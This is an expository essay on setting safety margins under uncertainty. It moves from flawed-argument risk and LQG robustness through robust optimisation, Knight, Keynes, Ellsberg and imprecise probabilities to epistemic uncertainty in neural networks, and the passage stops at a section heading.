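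Ord and colleagues classify the ways an argument can fail. To calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers choose a theory of gravity, model the relevant bodies and then do the arithmetic. A mistake at any of these steps can invalidate the answer. The usual distinction between model and parameter uncertainty leaves out arithmetic errors, such as the mixture of imperial and metric units that destroyed a NASA Mars probe in 1999.

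For a rough idea of how common serious flaws are, they cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. About 1–2% of drug administrations in hospitals involve a dosing error, even though mistakes can kill. These figures don't transfer directly to a risk assessment that several teams have checked, but they make a one in a billion chance of error look implausible.

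The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to justify. Many flaws would make little difference to the conclusion, and retraction data don't show how often a catastrophe follows from a flaw. If this risk were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall probability would be two in a billion, and the original report would have been nearly right. The formula therefore shows that the report's figure lacks support, not that the true risk is one in a million.

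For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that an error in the argument could just as well mean the risk is lower than stated. The correction is also tiny in such cases, and might change 10% to 10.001%. But a probability of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a physicist's spoken estimate that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider is below $10^{-40}$. Any plausible allowance for human error would raise the probability above that figure.

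Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, in answer to another objection, that the doubt can never be removed because every argument might be flawed. If each of two arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and the contribution from flawed arguments falls to about one in a billion. This works only if the arguments are independent. Two arguments that use the same theory or measurements can fail for the same reason, like two channels built on one design, so multiplying their chances of being wrong gives too low a number.

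### Optimal control with the wrong gain

A result from control theory shows that a design can be optimal for random noise and still have almost no tolerance for a mistake in the model. Control engineers call the system they want to control, such as an aircraft or a chemical reactor, the *plant*. A *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller assumes that the plant obeys known linear equations and that Gaussian noise disturbs both the plant and the sensors. A filter estimates the plant's state from noisy measurements, and a rule turns the estimate into commands. Under these assumptions, no other controller achieves a lower expected sum of squared deviations and squared control effort.

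Engineers knew that a controller of this family would tolerate sizeable errors in the model if it could read the state directly, without the filter. For example, the *gain*, which is how strongly the plant responds to a command, could be wrong by a factor of two. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such guarantee holds when the filter is included.

His proof is a counterexample, an unstable plant with two state variables. Let $m$ be the plant's actual gain divided by the gain the designer assumed, so that $m = 1$ means the model is right. Let $q$ be the weight that the designer puts on deviations and $s$ the strength of the noise that disturbs the plant, relative to the sensor noise. One condition for the controlled plant to stay stable is

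$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{fd}, \qquad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+s}.$$

With $q = s = 1$, both $f$ and $d$ are about 4.24, and the plant becomes unstable if the actual gain is more than 5.6% above the assumed one or about 8% below it. With $q = s = 100$, the upper tolerance is less than 0.7%, and it approaches zero as $q$ and $s$ grow. Designers had often thought such changes to the weights and noise levels made a controller less sensitive.

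The filter uses the assumed gain to predict how the plant will respond to each command. If the actual gain is higher, every prediction is wrong by an amount that depends on the command, and the controller reacts to the resulting errors with further commands. In Doyle's example, the deviations then grow without limit, even without noise. The Gaussian model may describe the noise perfectly, but it doesn't account for a wrong gain, which stays the same from one moment to the next and doesn't average out.

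Doyle claimed only that optimality doesn't guarantee robustness, not that every LQG controller is fragile, so designers must test the margins of each design. MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) similarly warns students that a controller may work very well at a gain of 1 but be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1. Both values are outside the stable range in Doyle's example with $q = s = 1$.

### Worst case over what?

A designer who has read Doyle might require stability for every gain between 0.8 and 1.2 times the assumed value. With this worst-case assumption, the designer doesn't have to say how likely each gain is, but still has to choose the range, and a worn actuator's gain could be 0.7 times the assumed value. The faulty gauge causes a similar problem for the plates. If it is off by 0.2 units, inspectors will pass plates with errors of up to 1.2 units, and a stack could be 120 units too tall.

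The equation from *Probing the Improbable* also covers this case. Let $\phi$ now be the probability that the uncertain quantities fall outside the stated set $U$. A correct worst-case design can't fail while they stay inside it, so $p_{\text{sound}} = 0$ and

$$P(X) = \phi\,p_{\text{flawed}} \le \phi.$$

Ord and colleagues point out that a catastrophe can have a positive probability even when a report calls it impossible, because the report might be mistaken. A worst-case bound can therefore fail too, since whoever chooses the set of cases it covers is making a judgement about what can happen. The proposed rule is less appealing to someone who doubts that judgement, because refusing to relax a worst-case assumption doesn't protect against a cause the assumption left out.

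Unexpected interactions between components are especially easy to leave out of a set of causes. Bloomfield and Rushby note that failures in complex systems often come from such interactions, even when each component works as specified. A designer who combines the worst faults of every component may still miss them. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many of these failures to drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, so that the analysis covers the machine and its immediate users but leaves out the wider organisation.

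Even so, the worst-case designer relies on fewer assumptions. A shared offset invalidates the 34.6-unit margin even when every plate is within tolerance, but 100 units is still enough. If the set is too small, however, a margin calculated from a generous distribution may cover more than the worst case does. The 114 units, for example, would have covered a stack in which every plate was 1.1 units too thick.

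### A worst case over distributions

Between trusting one distribution and using none, there is a compromise called *distributionally robust optimisation*. The designer lists a family $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions, called an *ambiguity set*, and chooses the design $x$ that does best under the least favourable member:

$$\min_x \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{loss}(x,u)\big].$$

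If $\mathcal{P}$ contains a single distribution, this is ordinary probabilistic design. If it contains every distribution on $U$, the least favourable one puts all its probability on the most harmful value, which gives worst-case design again. Sets between these extremes partly relax the worst case, and the designer's knowledge determines how far they can relax it.

One kind of ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, traces such sets back to work in the 1960s on generalisations of Chebyshev's inequality. For a total error with mean zero and variance $v$, the least favourable distribution gives

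$$P(S \ge t) = \frac{v}{v+t^2}.$$

With the stack's variance of 100/3, the designer needs 57 units of room for a violation probability of 1%, compared with 13 under the normal curve. For a probability of one in a thousand, the formula gives 182 units, so the plain worst case of 100 is the better bound. Knowing the mean and variance therefore helps at moderate probabilities, but not at the very small ones that safety engineers need. The variance of 100/3 also assumes that the plates are uncorrelated, which would be false if the gauge were faulty.

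Suppose instead that the designer knows the exact distribution of each plate's error, uniform between −1 and 1, but not how the plates depend on one another. In the 1% of stacks with the largest totals, the errors of any one plate can average at most 0.99, the average of the top 1% of its values. The room needed for a violation probability of 1% is therefore at most 99 units, and some forms of dependence require that much. Knowing each plate's distribution lowers the worst case only from 100 units to 99, so almost all of the reduction to 34.6 came from knowing that the plates were independent.

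Another way to build an ambiguity set starts from a *reference distribution*, usually the collected data, and adds everything within a certain distance of it. *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) describes the *Wasserstein distance* as a natural choice when a reference is available. Picture each distribution as a heap of sand. In its simplest version, the distance is the total amount of sand times the average distance it has to travel to turn one heap into the other, by the shortest route. The ambiguity set is then a ball of radius $r$ around the reference $P_N$:

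$$\mathcal{P} = \{P : d_W(P, P_N) \le r\}.$$

*Cross-Dock Door Design under Uncertainty* (2025) applies the method to freight terminal layout and stresses that the data may not represent the true distribution. The designer sets the radius according to how cautious to be about that mismatch.

Shifting every camera error by two centimetres moves the distribution by two centimetres. Making one frame in a thousand wrong by a further 20 metres moves it just as far, because 0.001 × 20 m = 0.02 m. A ball with a radius of two centimetres around the Gaussian model contains distributions in which a three-metre overestimate occurs in more than one frame in a hundred, compared with one in a billion under the Gaussian itself. The method can work well for average losses, which change little within such a ball, but it can't confirm that a large error is very improbable unless the radius is almost zero.

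The choice of distance also matters. *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization* (2025), on the design of structures, mentions the Kullback–Leibler divergence as an alternative to the Wasserstein distance. This divergence is infinite whenever a distribution gives some probability to an event that has zero probability under the reference distribution. A Kullback–Leibler ball around a distribution of road scenes without refrigerators therefore contains no distribution with refrigerators, however large its radius, while a Wasserstein ball can contain one.

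Sample size can guide the choice of radius if the sample comes from the conditions in which the system will be used. With 10,000 independent frames from the distance-measuring car, the distribution of recorded errors would typically be within a centimetre of the true one, so a radius of two centimetres would seem generous. But the sagging bracket shifts every error by 2.7 metres, and only a ball with a radius of at least about 2.7 metres would include the shifted distribution. An engineer could not infer that radius from frames recorded with a sound bracket, and one who knew enough to choose it could have fixed the bracket by tightening its bolts.

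## Can epistemic uncertainty be given a probability?

If the car's camera bracket is a new design, no engineer can look up how often it sags. Some writers conclude that its sagging has no probability. Others hold that the engineer can always assign one, and must do so for her decisions to be consistent. The proposed rule depends on who is right, because if every unknown can be given a probability, a chance constraint can cover refrigerators and brackets as well as sensor noise.

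### When there is nothing to count

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is calculation, as with a fair die, whose faces are equally likely. The second is counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires, which requires a class of houses similar enough for the count to be meaningful. The third is estimation, when no such class exists. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory. He measures what he can, but his situation is so unusual that he could not learn from a table of earlier expansions how likely he is to be wrong. Knight called the first two kinds, which are measurable, "risk" and the third "uncertainty", much as Hansson does.

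Knight accepted that people like the manufacturer attach a degree of confidence to their estimates. This looks like a probability because it is also a fraction. He thought that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference in a single, isolated decision. It does matter when someone groups many cases, because an insurer with ten thousand similar houses can turn fires into a predictable yearly cost, and nobody can do this as reliably with ten thousand guesses of unknown quality. A margin below the worst case relies on the same kind of grouping, since it assumes that errors cancel or that failures stay rare over many uses.

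Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, reached a similar conclusion from logic. He treated a probability as a relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it. Some probabilities have numerical values, others can only be ranked, and some pairs can't even be ranked. For a walker who knows no statistics about lightning, a thunderstorm lowers the probability of getting home alive, but by no definite amount. Other evidence can also make statistics irrelevant. The historian Edward Gibbon worked out his life expectancy from actuarial tables, and Keynes remarks that a doctor's opinion would have made that precision useless.

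One of Keynes's examples of probabilities that cannot be ranked resembles safety testing. One set of experiments is larger, another varies the conditions more carefully, and a third aims at a broader conclusion. Keynes thought there was no answer to which of the three conclusions is most probable. Comparing a million test miles in Phoenix with 100,000 miles spread over twenty cities is difficult for much the same reason.

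Keynes also rejected the reply that these probabilities exist but are unknown. If new evidence yields a number, that number is the probability given the new evidence, and the probability given the old evidence still has no number. He allowed that people can often place a case between two similar cases that have numbers. Courts and engineers sometimes have to act as if they had a number. In one lawsuit Keynes discussed, a woman had lost her chance to compete, as one of 50 candidates, for a prize. The judge accepted that nobody could assess her chance precisely, but ruled that this didn't excuse the wrongdoer from paying damages.

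### Prices that guarantee a loss

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), Ramsey examined Keynes's theory before presenting his own. He proposed to measure a belief by how far its holder would act on it, so that someone who would only just accept a bet at odds of two to one believes in the outcome to degree one third. Bruno de Finetti used the same idea to argue that degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability.

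Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the car overestimates a distance by more than three metres at any time this month, and nothing otherwise. The engineer has to name a price at which she would either buy or sell it. She names £30 for this ticket and £80 for a second one, which pays £100 if no such error occurs. An opponent sells her both tickets for £110. Exactly one of them will pay, so she loses £10 whatever the car does. If her prices had been £30 and £60, the opponent would have bought both tickets from her for £90, and she would have had to pay out £100. She avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to £100.

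A similar trick works on events that exclude each other. If she prices "the first error happens on a Monday" at £10, "it happens on a Tuesday" at £20 and "it happens on one of those two days" at £40, the opponent sells her the last ticket and buys the other two. If the first error comes on either day, the £100 she receives goes straight back to the opponent, and in every case she is £10 down. With prices expressed as fractions of £100, the two requirements are

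$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B),$$

where $A$ and $B$ can't both happen. Prices that allow no certain loss are therefore probabilities.

This argument doesn't require a frequency. It doesn't require a list of causes either, because the first ticket pays out on an overestimate whatever caused it. An engineer who has never thought about brackets can still price the ticket and add something for surprises. The statistician Dennis Lindley, who argued that probability is the only sound way to describe uncertainty, advised leaving room for surprises. Under what he called Cromwell's rule, nobody should give a probability of exactly zero or one to anything that logic doesn't settle, since no amount of evidence could then change that probability.

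De Finetti's second argument involves no gambling opponent. The engineer states a number for each of the two outcomes, and her penalty is the sum of the squared differences between those numbers and what happens, counting 1 for the outcome that occurs and 0 for the other. Her 0.3 and 0.8 give a penalty of 1.13 if the large error occurs and 0.13 if it doesn't. The numbers 0.25 and 0.75, which add up to one, give lower penalties in both cases, 1.125 and 0.125, so she has no reason to keep the first pair.

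In 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage replaced prices with choices between actions. He showed that if a person's choices satisfy a few postulates, she chooses as though she had assigned a probability to every event and maximised the expected value of the outcome to her. One postulate requires her to be able to compare any two actions, even if she judges them equally good. Another, the *sure-thing principle*, says that her choice between two actions must not depend on cases in which both have the same result. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis*, which is critical of the Bayesian school, says the school claims that a single distribution can model any uncertainty, whatever its origin.

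### Thirty red balls and sixty others

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that many careful people make and that no assignment of probabilities can explain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and the table lists what each of four bets pays in dollars.

| Bet | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn |
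|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Offered a choice between the bets on red and on black, most of the people Ellsberg asked took red. Between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", they took "black or yellow". Suppose that they had probabilities $p_R$, $p_B$ and $p_Y$ for the three colours. Preferring red to black means that

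$$p_R > p_B.$$

Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that

$$p_B + p_Y > p_R + p_Y, \quad\text{so}\quad p_B > p_R.$$

No probabilities satisfy both, however much the person values 100 dollars. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets is the first pair with 100 dollars added to each bet if the ball is yellow.

People who choose this way pick the bets with known odds. Red wins with probability 1/3 and "black or yellow" with probability 2/3, while black could win with any probability from 0 to 2/3. Ellsberg called this uncertainty about the odds *ambiguity*. It depends on how much information someone has about the odds, how reliable that information is and whether it conflicts.

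A Bayesian replies that these choices are mistakes. There is no reason to think black more likely than yellow, so each colour has a probability of 1/3 and the two bets in each pair are equally good. That probability already accounts for the possibility that the urn holds few black balls, which is balanced by the equal chance that it holds many, so giving the bad case extra weight counts it twice. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa was tempted by the common choices but felt guilty about them, and thought that people might need more practice with the postulates.

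A coin makes the Bayesian case more vivid. Suppose the player may toss it to decide between betting on black and on yellow. If the urn holds $b$ black balls, the chance of winning is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{b}{90} + \frac12\cdot\frac{60-b}{90} = \frac13,$$

whatever $b$ is. The toss has turned an ambiguous bet into one with the same known odds as red. Ellsberg notes that his subjects, unlike some of Raiffa's students, could not choose their colour in this way. An engineer usually can't either, since no coin toss decides whether the bracket sags up or down.

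Ellsberg reported that a number of people kept to their choices after he had shown them the conflict. Savage was among them when Ellsberg last tested him. Ellsberg claimed only that their behaviour is deliberate and follows a pattern, not that they were right. The pattern may also be weaker than his informal survey suggests. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the odds at which people became indifferent between the known and the ambiguous bets, and found ambiguity aversion only as a secondary effect. A survey can't show which choices are reasonable. To show that, critics of the single probability need an alternative that doesn't expose its users to a guaranteed loss.

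### From one probability to a set

The betting argument assumes that the engineer will buy and sell at the same price. Suppose she will pay at most £10 for the ticket on a three-metre error and sell it for no less than £40. Her limits for the opposite ticket are then £60 and £90. An opponent who sells her both tickets collects at most £70, and one who buys both from her pays at least £130. She declines some trades, but nobody can force a loss on her.

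The statistician Peter Walley built a theory on such gaps in 1991. It describes the engineer's state of knowledge by a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions, and gives each event a *lower* and an *upper probability*:

$$\underline{P}(A) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} P(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} P(A).$$

The lower probability corresponds to her highest buying price and the upper probability to her lowest selling price. In Ellsberg's urn, the lower and upper probabilities of red are both 1/3, while those of black are 0 and 2/3.

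A set doesn't by itself say what to choose. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a *maximin* rule, under which the decision-maker calculates each action's expected payoff under every distribution in the set and takes the action whose lowest figure is highest. Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same idea to designs. Ellsberg had already suggested a milder rule, which mixes the worst expected payoff with the best estimate:

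$$\rho \times \text{best estimate} + (1-\rho) \times \text{worst case}.$$

The weight $\rho$ represents confidence in the estimate. The table gives the values in dollars when the three colours are equally likely under the best estimate.

| Bet | Best estimate | Worst case in the set | Mixture, $\rho$ = 1/4 | Mixture, $\rho$ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Black | 33 | 0 | 8 | 25 |
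| Red or yellow | 67 | 33 | 42 | 58 |
| Black or yellow | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

Both rules reproduce the common choices. As confidence grows, the mixture approaches the best estimate and the preference for known odds fades. Aven and Zio (2011) list several related methods that risk analysts can use instead of single probabilities, including random sets and possibility theory.

### A box around a bell curve

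Engineers often represent a set of distributions as a *probability box*, or p-box. It consists of two curves, and the only constraint on the uncertain quantity is that its cumulative distribution lies between them.

Suppose that the camera's errors are normal with a standard deviation of half a metre, but that the mechanics who fit the camera can only promise an average error $\mu$ between −0.5 and 0.5 metres. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that an error is at most $x$ metres, and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. For a given $\mu$, $F(x) = \Phi\big((x-\mu)/0.5\big)$. Sliding $\mu$ from one end of its interval to the other sweeps out the box

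$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-0.5}{0.5}\right) \;\le\; F(x) \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{x+0.5}{0.5}\right).$$

The probability of an overestimate larger than $x$ is $1-F(x)$, so the two edges of the box give its range.

| Overestimate of more than | Lowest probability | If $\mu$ = 0 | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1 in 741 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6 |
| 2 metres | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 741 |
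| 3 metres | 1 in 780 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 3.5 million |

An uncertainty of half a metre in the average changes the probabilities far more in the tail than near the centre. The highest probability of exceeding one metre is about 120 times the lowest, and for three metres the ratio is over 200,000. The single estimate of one in a billion for three metres lies well inside that range.

To keep the probability at or below one in a billion throughout the box, the engineer needs a margin of 3.5 metres. Three metres cover the noise at six standard deviations, and the other half metre covers the largest possible offset. She assumes the worst case for the unknown offset but not for the random noise, as the proposed rule recommends. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes a similar emerging consensus in engineering that ordinary probability theory handles random variation,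 while a lack of knowledge may need another method.

A Bayesian would put a distribution on $\mu$ as well. If every value between −0.5 and 0.5 is equally likely, the average probability of a three-metre overestimate is one in 37 million. This is 27 times the probability for a perfectly fitted camera and about a tenth of the probability when $\mu$ is 0.5. An engineer can compare this single number directly with a requirement, but it relies on the even spread of $\mu$, which the mechanics did not guarantee. Neither method covers the sagging bracket, whose offset is far outside the interval.

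### What the wide set costs

The maximin rule can be absurdly cautious. In Ellsberg's urn, it ranks a bet that pays one dollar on red above a bet that pays 100 dollars on black, because the worst expected payoff is 33 cents for red and nothing for black. Ellsberg objected that looking only at the worst case ignores any evidence about the other cases. His mixture with $\rho$ = 1/4 ranks the 100-dollar bet higher.

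This caution also favours whatever is already in use. Suppose an old driver-assistance system is involved in ten deaths a year, and a new one would be involved in between two and eleven. Under the maximin rule, we would keep the old system, even if nearly all the evidence suggested that the new one's figure would be near two. Ellsberg acknowledged this bias, and added that confidence in a familiar practice may come from ignoring some of its dangers.

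A wide set of prior opinions can also fail to narrow as evidence comes in. Suppose an engineer knows nothing about a pump's probability of failing on demand, and includes every possible prior in her set. One of those priors is as firm as if it were based on a million demands, half of them failures. After 1,000 demands without a failure, its estimate of the failure probability falls only from 50% to 49.95%. The set also contains even firmer priors centred on every value between zero and one, and their estimates move even less, so the range stays as wide as it was before the test.

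Walley's repair is to limit how firm the opinions may be. If each counts for no more than $s$ observations, then after $k$ failures in $n$ demands the probability of failure on the next demand lies between

$$\frac{k}{n+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

With $s$ = 2, a thousand demands without a failure narrow the range to between 0 and 0.2%. But the data don't determine $s$, so choosing it is open to the same objection as choosing a Bayesian prior. The formula also doesn't greatly reduce the testing needed to establish very small probabilities. An upper limit of one in a billion takes about two billion demands without a failure, not far from the three billion that the rule of three requires.

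New information sometimes widens a range of probabilities, an effect that the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman named *dilation*. A friend tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn of black and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. She says only that she got either heads and black or tails and yellow. Before she spoke, the probability of heads was 1/2. Now it equals the probability of drawing black, which could be anything from zero to one. A Bayesian who considers the two colours equally likely stays at 1/2. Someone who uses the whole range might prefer not to hear the friend's report, which is awkward for a theory meant to describe the value of evidence.

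### A label that depends on the model

The argument so far has assumed that an engineer can tell which part of an error is random and which part comes from ignorance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, make the distinction depend on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. For example, if a factory will roll a plate next year, the uncertainty about its thickness is aleatory for the designer of the housing. Once the plate exists, that uncertainty becomes epistemic because a worker can measure the thickness with a micrometer.

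Most models contain both statistical and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind varies at random, but engineers estimate the statistics of that variation from historical records, and more records would improve the estimates. The standard deviation in a Gaussian error model is also an estimate that more data would improve.

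Even if the label is partly a matter of choice, it often affects what a study tells the people who have to decide. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give a reason, which is that uncertainty shared by several components makes their failures depend on one another, as with the city's pumps. PNNL, an American national laboratory, mentions the view that an ambiguous label is unimportant as long as it doesn't affect what the study tells decision-makers.

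If the camera's offset $\mu$ is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, as the Bayesian assumes, the chance of a three-metre overestimate in any single frame is one in 37 million. If each car processes ten frames a second for 10,000 hours, the chance that it makes at least one such error in its lifetime depends on how often a new offset arises.

| How the offset arises | Cars with at least one three-metre overestimate |
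|---|---|
| Anew in every frame | More than 99.9% |
| Once for each car, when a mechanic fits the camera | About 46% |
| Once for the whole model, in the design | Almost none, almost all or any share in between |

A Bayesian can express each of the three rows as a joint distribution over all the frames and cars. It would be a mistake to write down the probability for one frame and treat the other frames and cars as independent. In the last row, for example, measuring the offset in one car would reveal it for the whole fleet.

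Keeping the two kinds of uncertainty apart also makes the final number easier to interpret. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* notes that if the input distributions contain only random variation, the calculated reliability is the share of systems that will meet the requirement in the long run. If the distributions also include doubt about the design, the result is partly a degree of belief and need not match the share of actual systems that meet the requirement. Separating the two takes work. According to the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, one procedure for estimating earthquake hazard requires the separation throughout, and much or even most of the effort in following it would go into handling uncertainty.

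### When a number can shrink a margin

Two engineers may both estimate that a pump has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on the next demand. One bases her estimate on the equivalent of 1,000 demands with one failure, and the other on the equivalent of 100,000 demands with 100 failures. If the pump then fails on the next demand, the first estimate doubles to about one in 500, while the second rises only to about one in 990. Bayesian theory therefore represents the strength of evidence by how far an estimate shifts in response to new evidence. But for a single bet on the next demand, it treats the two estimates alike. One paper in the Society for Risk Analysis' *ARMSG Best of list April 2019* (2020) recommends that risk analysts report a judgement of the strength of their knowledge alongside the probability, so that whoever sets the margin can see the difference.

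A numerical estimate that isn't based on a class of similar cases can still be trustworthy if the people or methods that produced it have a good record. Knight noticed that people judge an estimate partly by how often its author has been right on other matters. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a forum post about forecasts of AI risk, makes the related suggestion that people can use their model's successful predictions and other outside evidence, rather than its contents, to estimate the probability that it has missed something.

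Such a record is far too short to support a probability as low as one in a billion. If a company has issued 10,000 risk assessments and found none flawed, the rule of three still allows for a flaw rate of up to three in 10,000. A Bayesian who puts that much doubt into the flawed-model formula will rarely arrive at one in a billion either. At that level, both schools would refuse to cut the margin.

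They disagree about cases like the camera with the uncertain offset. If the requirement is one in ten million, a margin of three metres satisfies it on the Bayesian average of one in 37 million, but not at the largest offset in the interval, where the probability is one in 3.5 million. Someone who wants the requirement met across the whole interval would ask for another ten centimetres. Both sides can calculate the Bayesian figure, but they disagree about whether it justifies the smaller margin. If the even spread of offsets comes from measurements on 500 cars, it describes the fleet, and there is a good case for a three-metre margin. If it only expresses that nobody knows the offset, the true value could just as well be near the top of the interval in every car, and the Bayesian figure does not justify omitting the extra ten centimetres.

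## Can a learned model report what it does not know?

An engineer can judge in advance how firmly a camera sits in its bracket, but not how far to trust a neural network's output on each of the billions of images it will process. Software would have to make that judgment for each image. If it could do so reliably, the car could slow down for a refrigerator and keep its ordinary margin for a van.

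The variance that a depth network outputs with each distance is not enough to measure epistemic uncertainty. Training fits the variance to the scatter in the training data, so for an object unlike any in that data, such as a refrigerator, the network extrapolates the variance as well as the distance. Many methods therefore add a *second-order distribution*, a distribution over the predictions that the training data leave plausible, and use its spread to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

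### Where the spread comes from

A *Bayesian neural network* starts from a prior distribution over its weights $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and updates it with the training data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta).$$

Software then draws several sets of weights from the result and compares their predictions. An exact calculation is infeasible for a network with millions of weights, so developers approximate it. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the network several times and switches off randomly chosen units each time. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), who call epistemic estimation methods fundamentally incomplete, say that some other approximations often capture only one region of plausible weights. The choice of prior also becomes quite arbitrary in a large network.

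A *deep ensemble* is simpler. Developers train perhaps ten networks on the same data from different random starting weights, and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. For distances, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid \theta]\big).$$

Suppose three networks estimate that a van is 29, 30 and 31 metres away, each with a standard deviation of half a metre. The average predicted variance, 0.25 square metres, is the statistical part of the uncertainty. The variance of the three distances, 0.67 square metres, is the epistemic part. But if all three networks learned from the same cars to detect a strong edge on the road, they may all classify a refrigerator as flat road, and the epistemic part will be close to zero.

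An *evidential network* outputs the second-order distribution directly, in a single pass. For an image that may show an obstacle, it might output the equivalent of 7 votes for an obstacle and 3 against, or 700 for and 300 against. Both mean a probability of 70%, but the second implies much more evidence.

Training does little to make the network's number of votes correct. Suppose 70% of the training images of a certain kind show an obstacle. If the developer averages the loss over all the probabilities that the votes leave plausible, any spread around 70% adds to the loss, so training favours complete certainty even if there were only ten such images. If the developer instead calculates the loss of the average probability, votes of 7 to 3 and 700 to 300 have the same loss, so the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

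Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that the losses then in use give models no incentive to represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. They extended the argument in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), which concludes that there seems to be no loss that rewards faithful second-order predictions the way standard losses reward faithful ordinary probabilities. Developers add a penalty to keep the predicted spread from collapsing. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compared the resulting estimates with the variation among retrained models and found that the estimates depended on the strength of this penalty at every sample size. The size of an evidential estimate therefore has no fixed meaning, though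 the estimate may still be useful for ranking images.

### Two models that disagree completely

For yes-or-no questions and other classifications, researchers usually measure uncertainty by *entropy*. If a model gives outcome $y$ the probability $p(y)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none.

Let $p_\theta$ be the prediction of one plausible model and $\bar p = \mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]$ the average over all of them. Because $\bar p$ is an average, we can write its entropy as

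$$H(\bar p) = -\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_y p_\theta(y)\log_2 \bar p(y)\Big].$$

Replacing $\log_2 \bar p$ with $\log_2 p_\theta - \log_2(p_\theta/\bar p)$ splits this into two terms:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{statistical}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_y p_\theta(y)\log_2\frac{p_\theta(y)}{\bar p(y)}\Big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The first term is the average entropy of the individual models. The second measures how far the models are from their average. It equals the *mutual information* between the outcome and the choice of model, which is how much we expect to learn about the right model by observing one outcome.

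Suppose the data leave two models equally plausible. One gives an obstacle a probability of 0, and the other gives it a probability of 1. The average is one half, so the total entropy is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Each model is certain, so the statistical term is zero and the whole bit is epistemic. If both models had given a probability of one half, the total would still be one bit, but all of it would be statistical.

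ICLR Blogposts explains that a rival school would call the epistemic uncertainty in the first case close to zero, because this school measures how many models are still plausible and the data have ruled out all but two. By this standard, epistemic uncertainty is greatest when every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. In that case, the entropy formula gives an average entropy of 0.72 bits and an epistemic term of only 0.28 bits, much less than for the two opposed models. Another school measures how much training data lies near the input, which the example doesn't specify.

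These definitions suit different purposes. With the two opposed models, a single labelled image would settle which one is right, so the mutual information is high. If every probability is still plausible, one label provides little information, and finding the right value may take thousands of labels. The first measure is reasonable for choosing which image to label next, while the second is better for judging how close the learning is to complete. A car that brakes whenever an obstacle has a 50% probability needs neither measure to make that decision.

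Adding the two parts also requires care with units. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that total uncertainty, measured by the width of the prediction interval, doesn't split into a sum even for a straight-line fit. The width depends on the square root of the noise variance plus the variance of the fitted line. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the fitted line has one of 0.5, the combined standard deviation is 1.12, not 1.5.

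### Do the two estimates measure different things?

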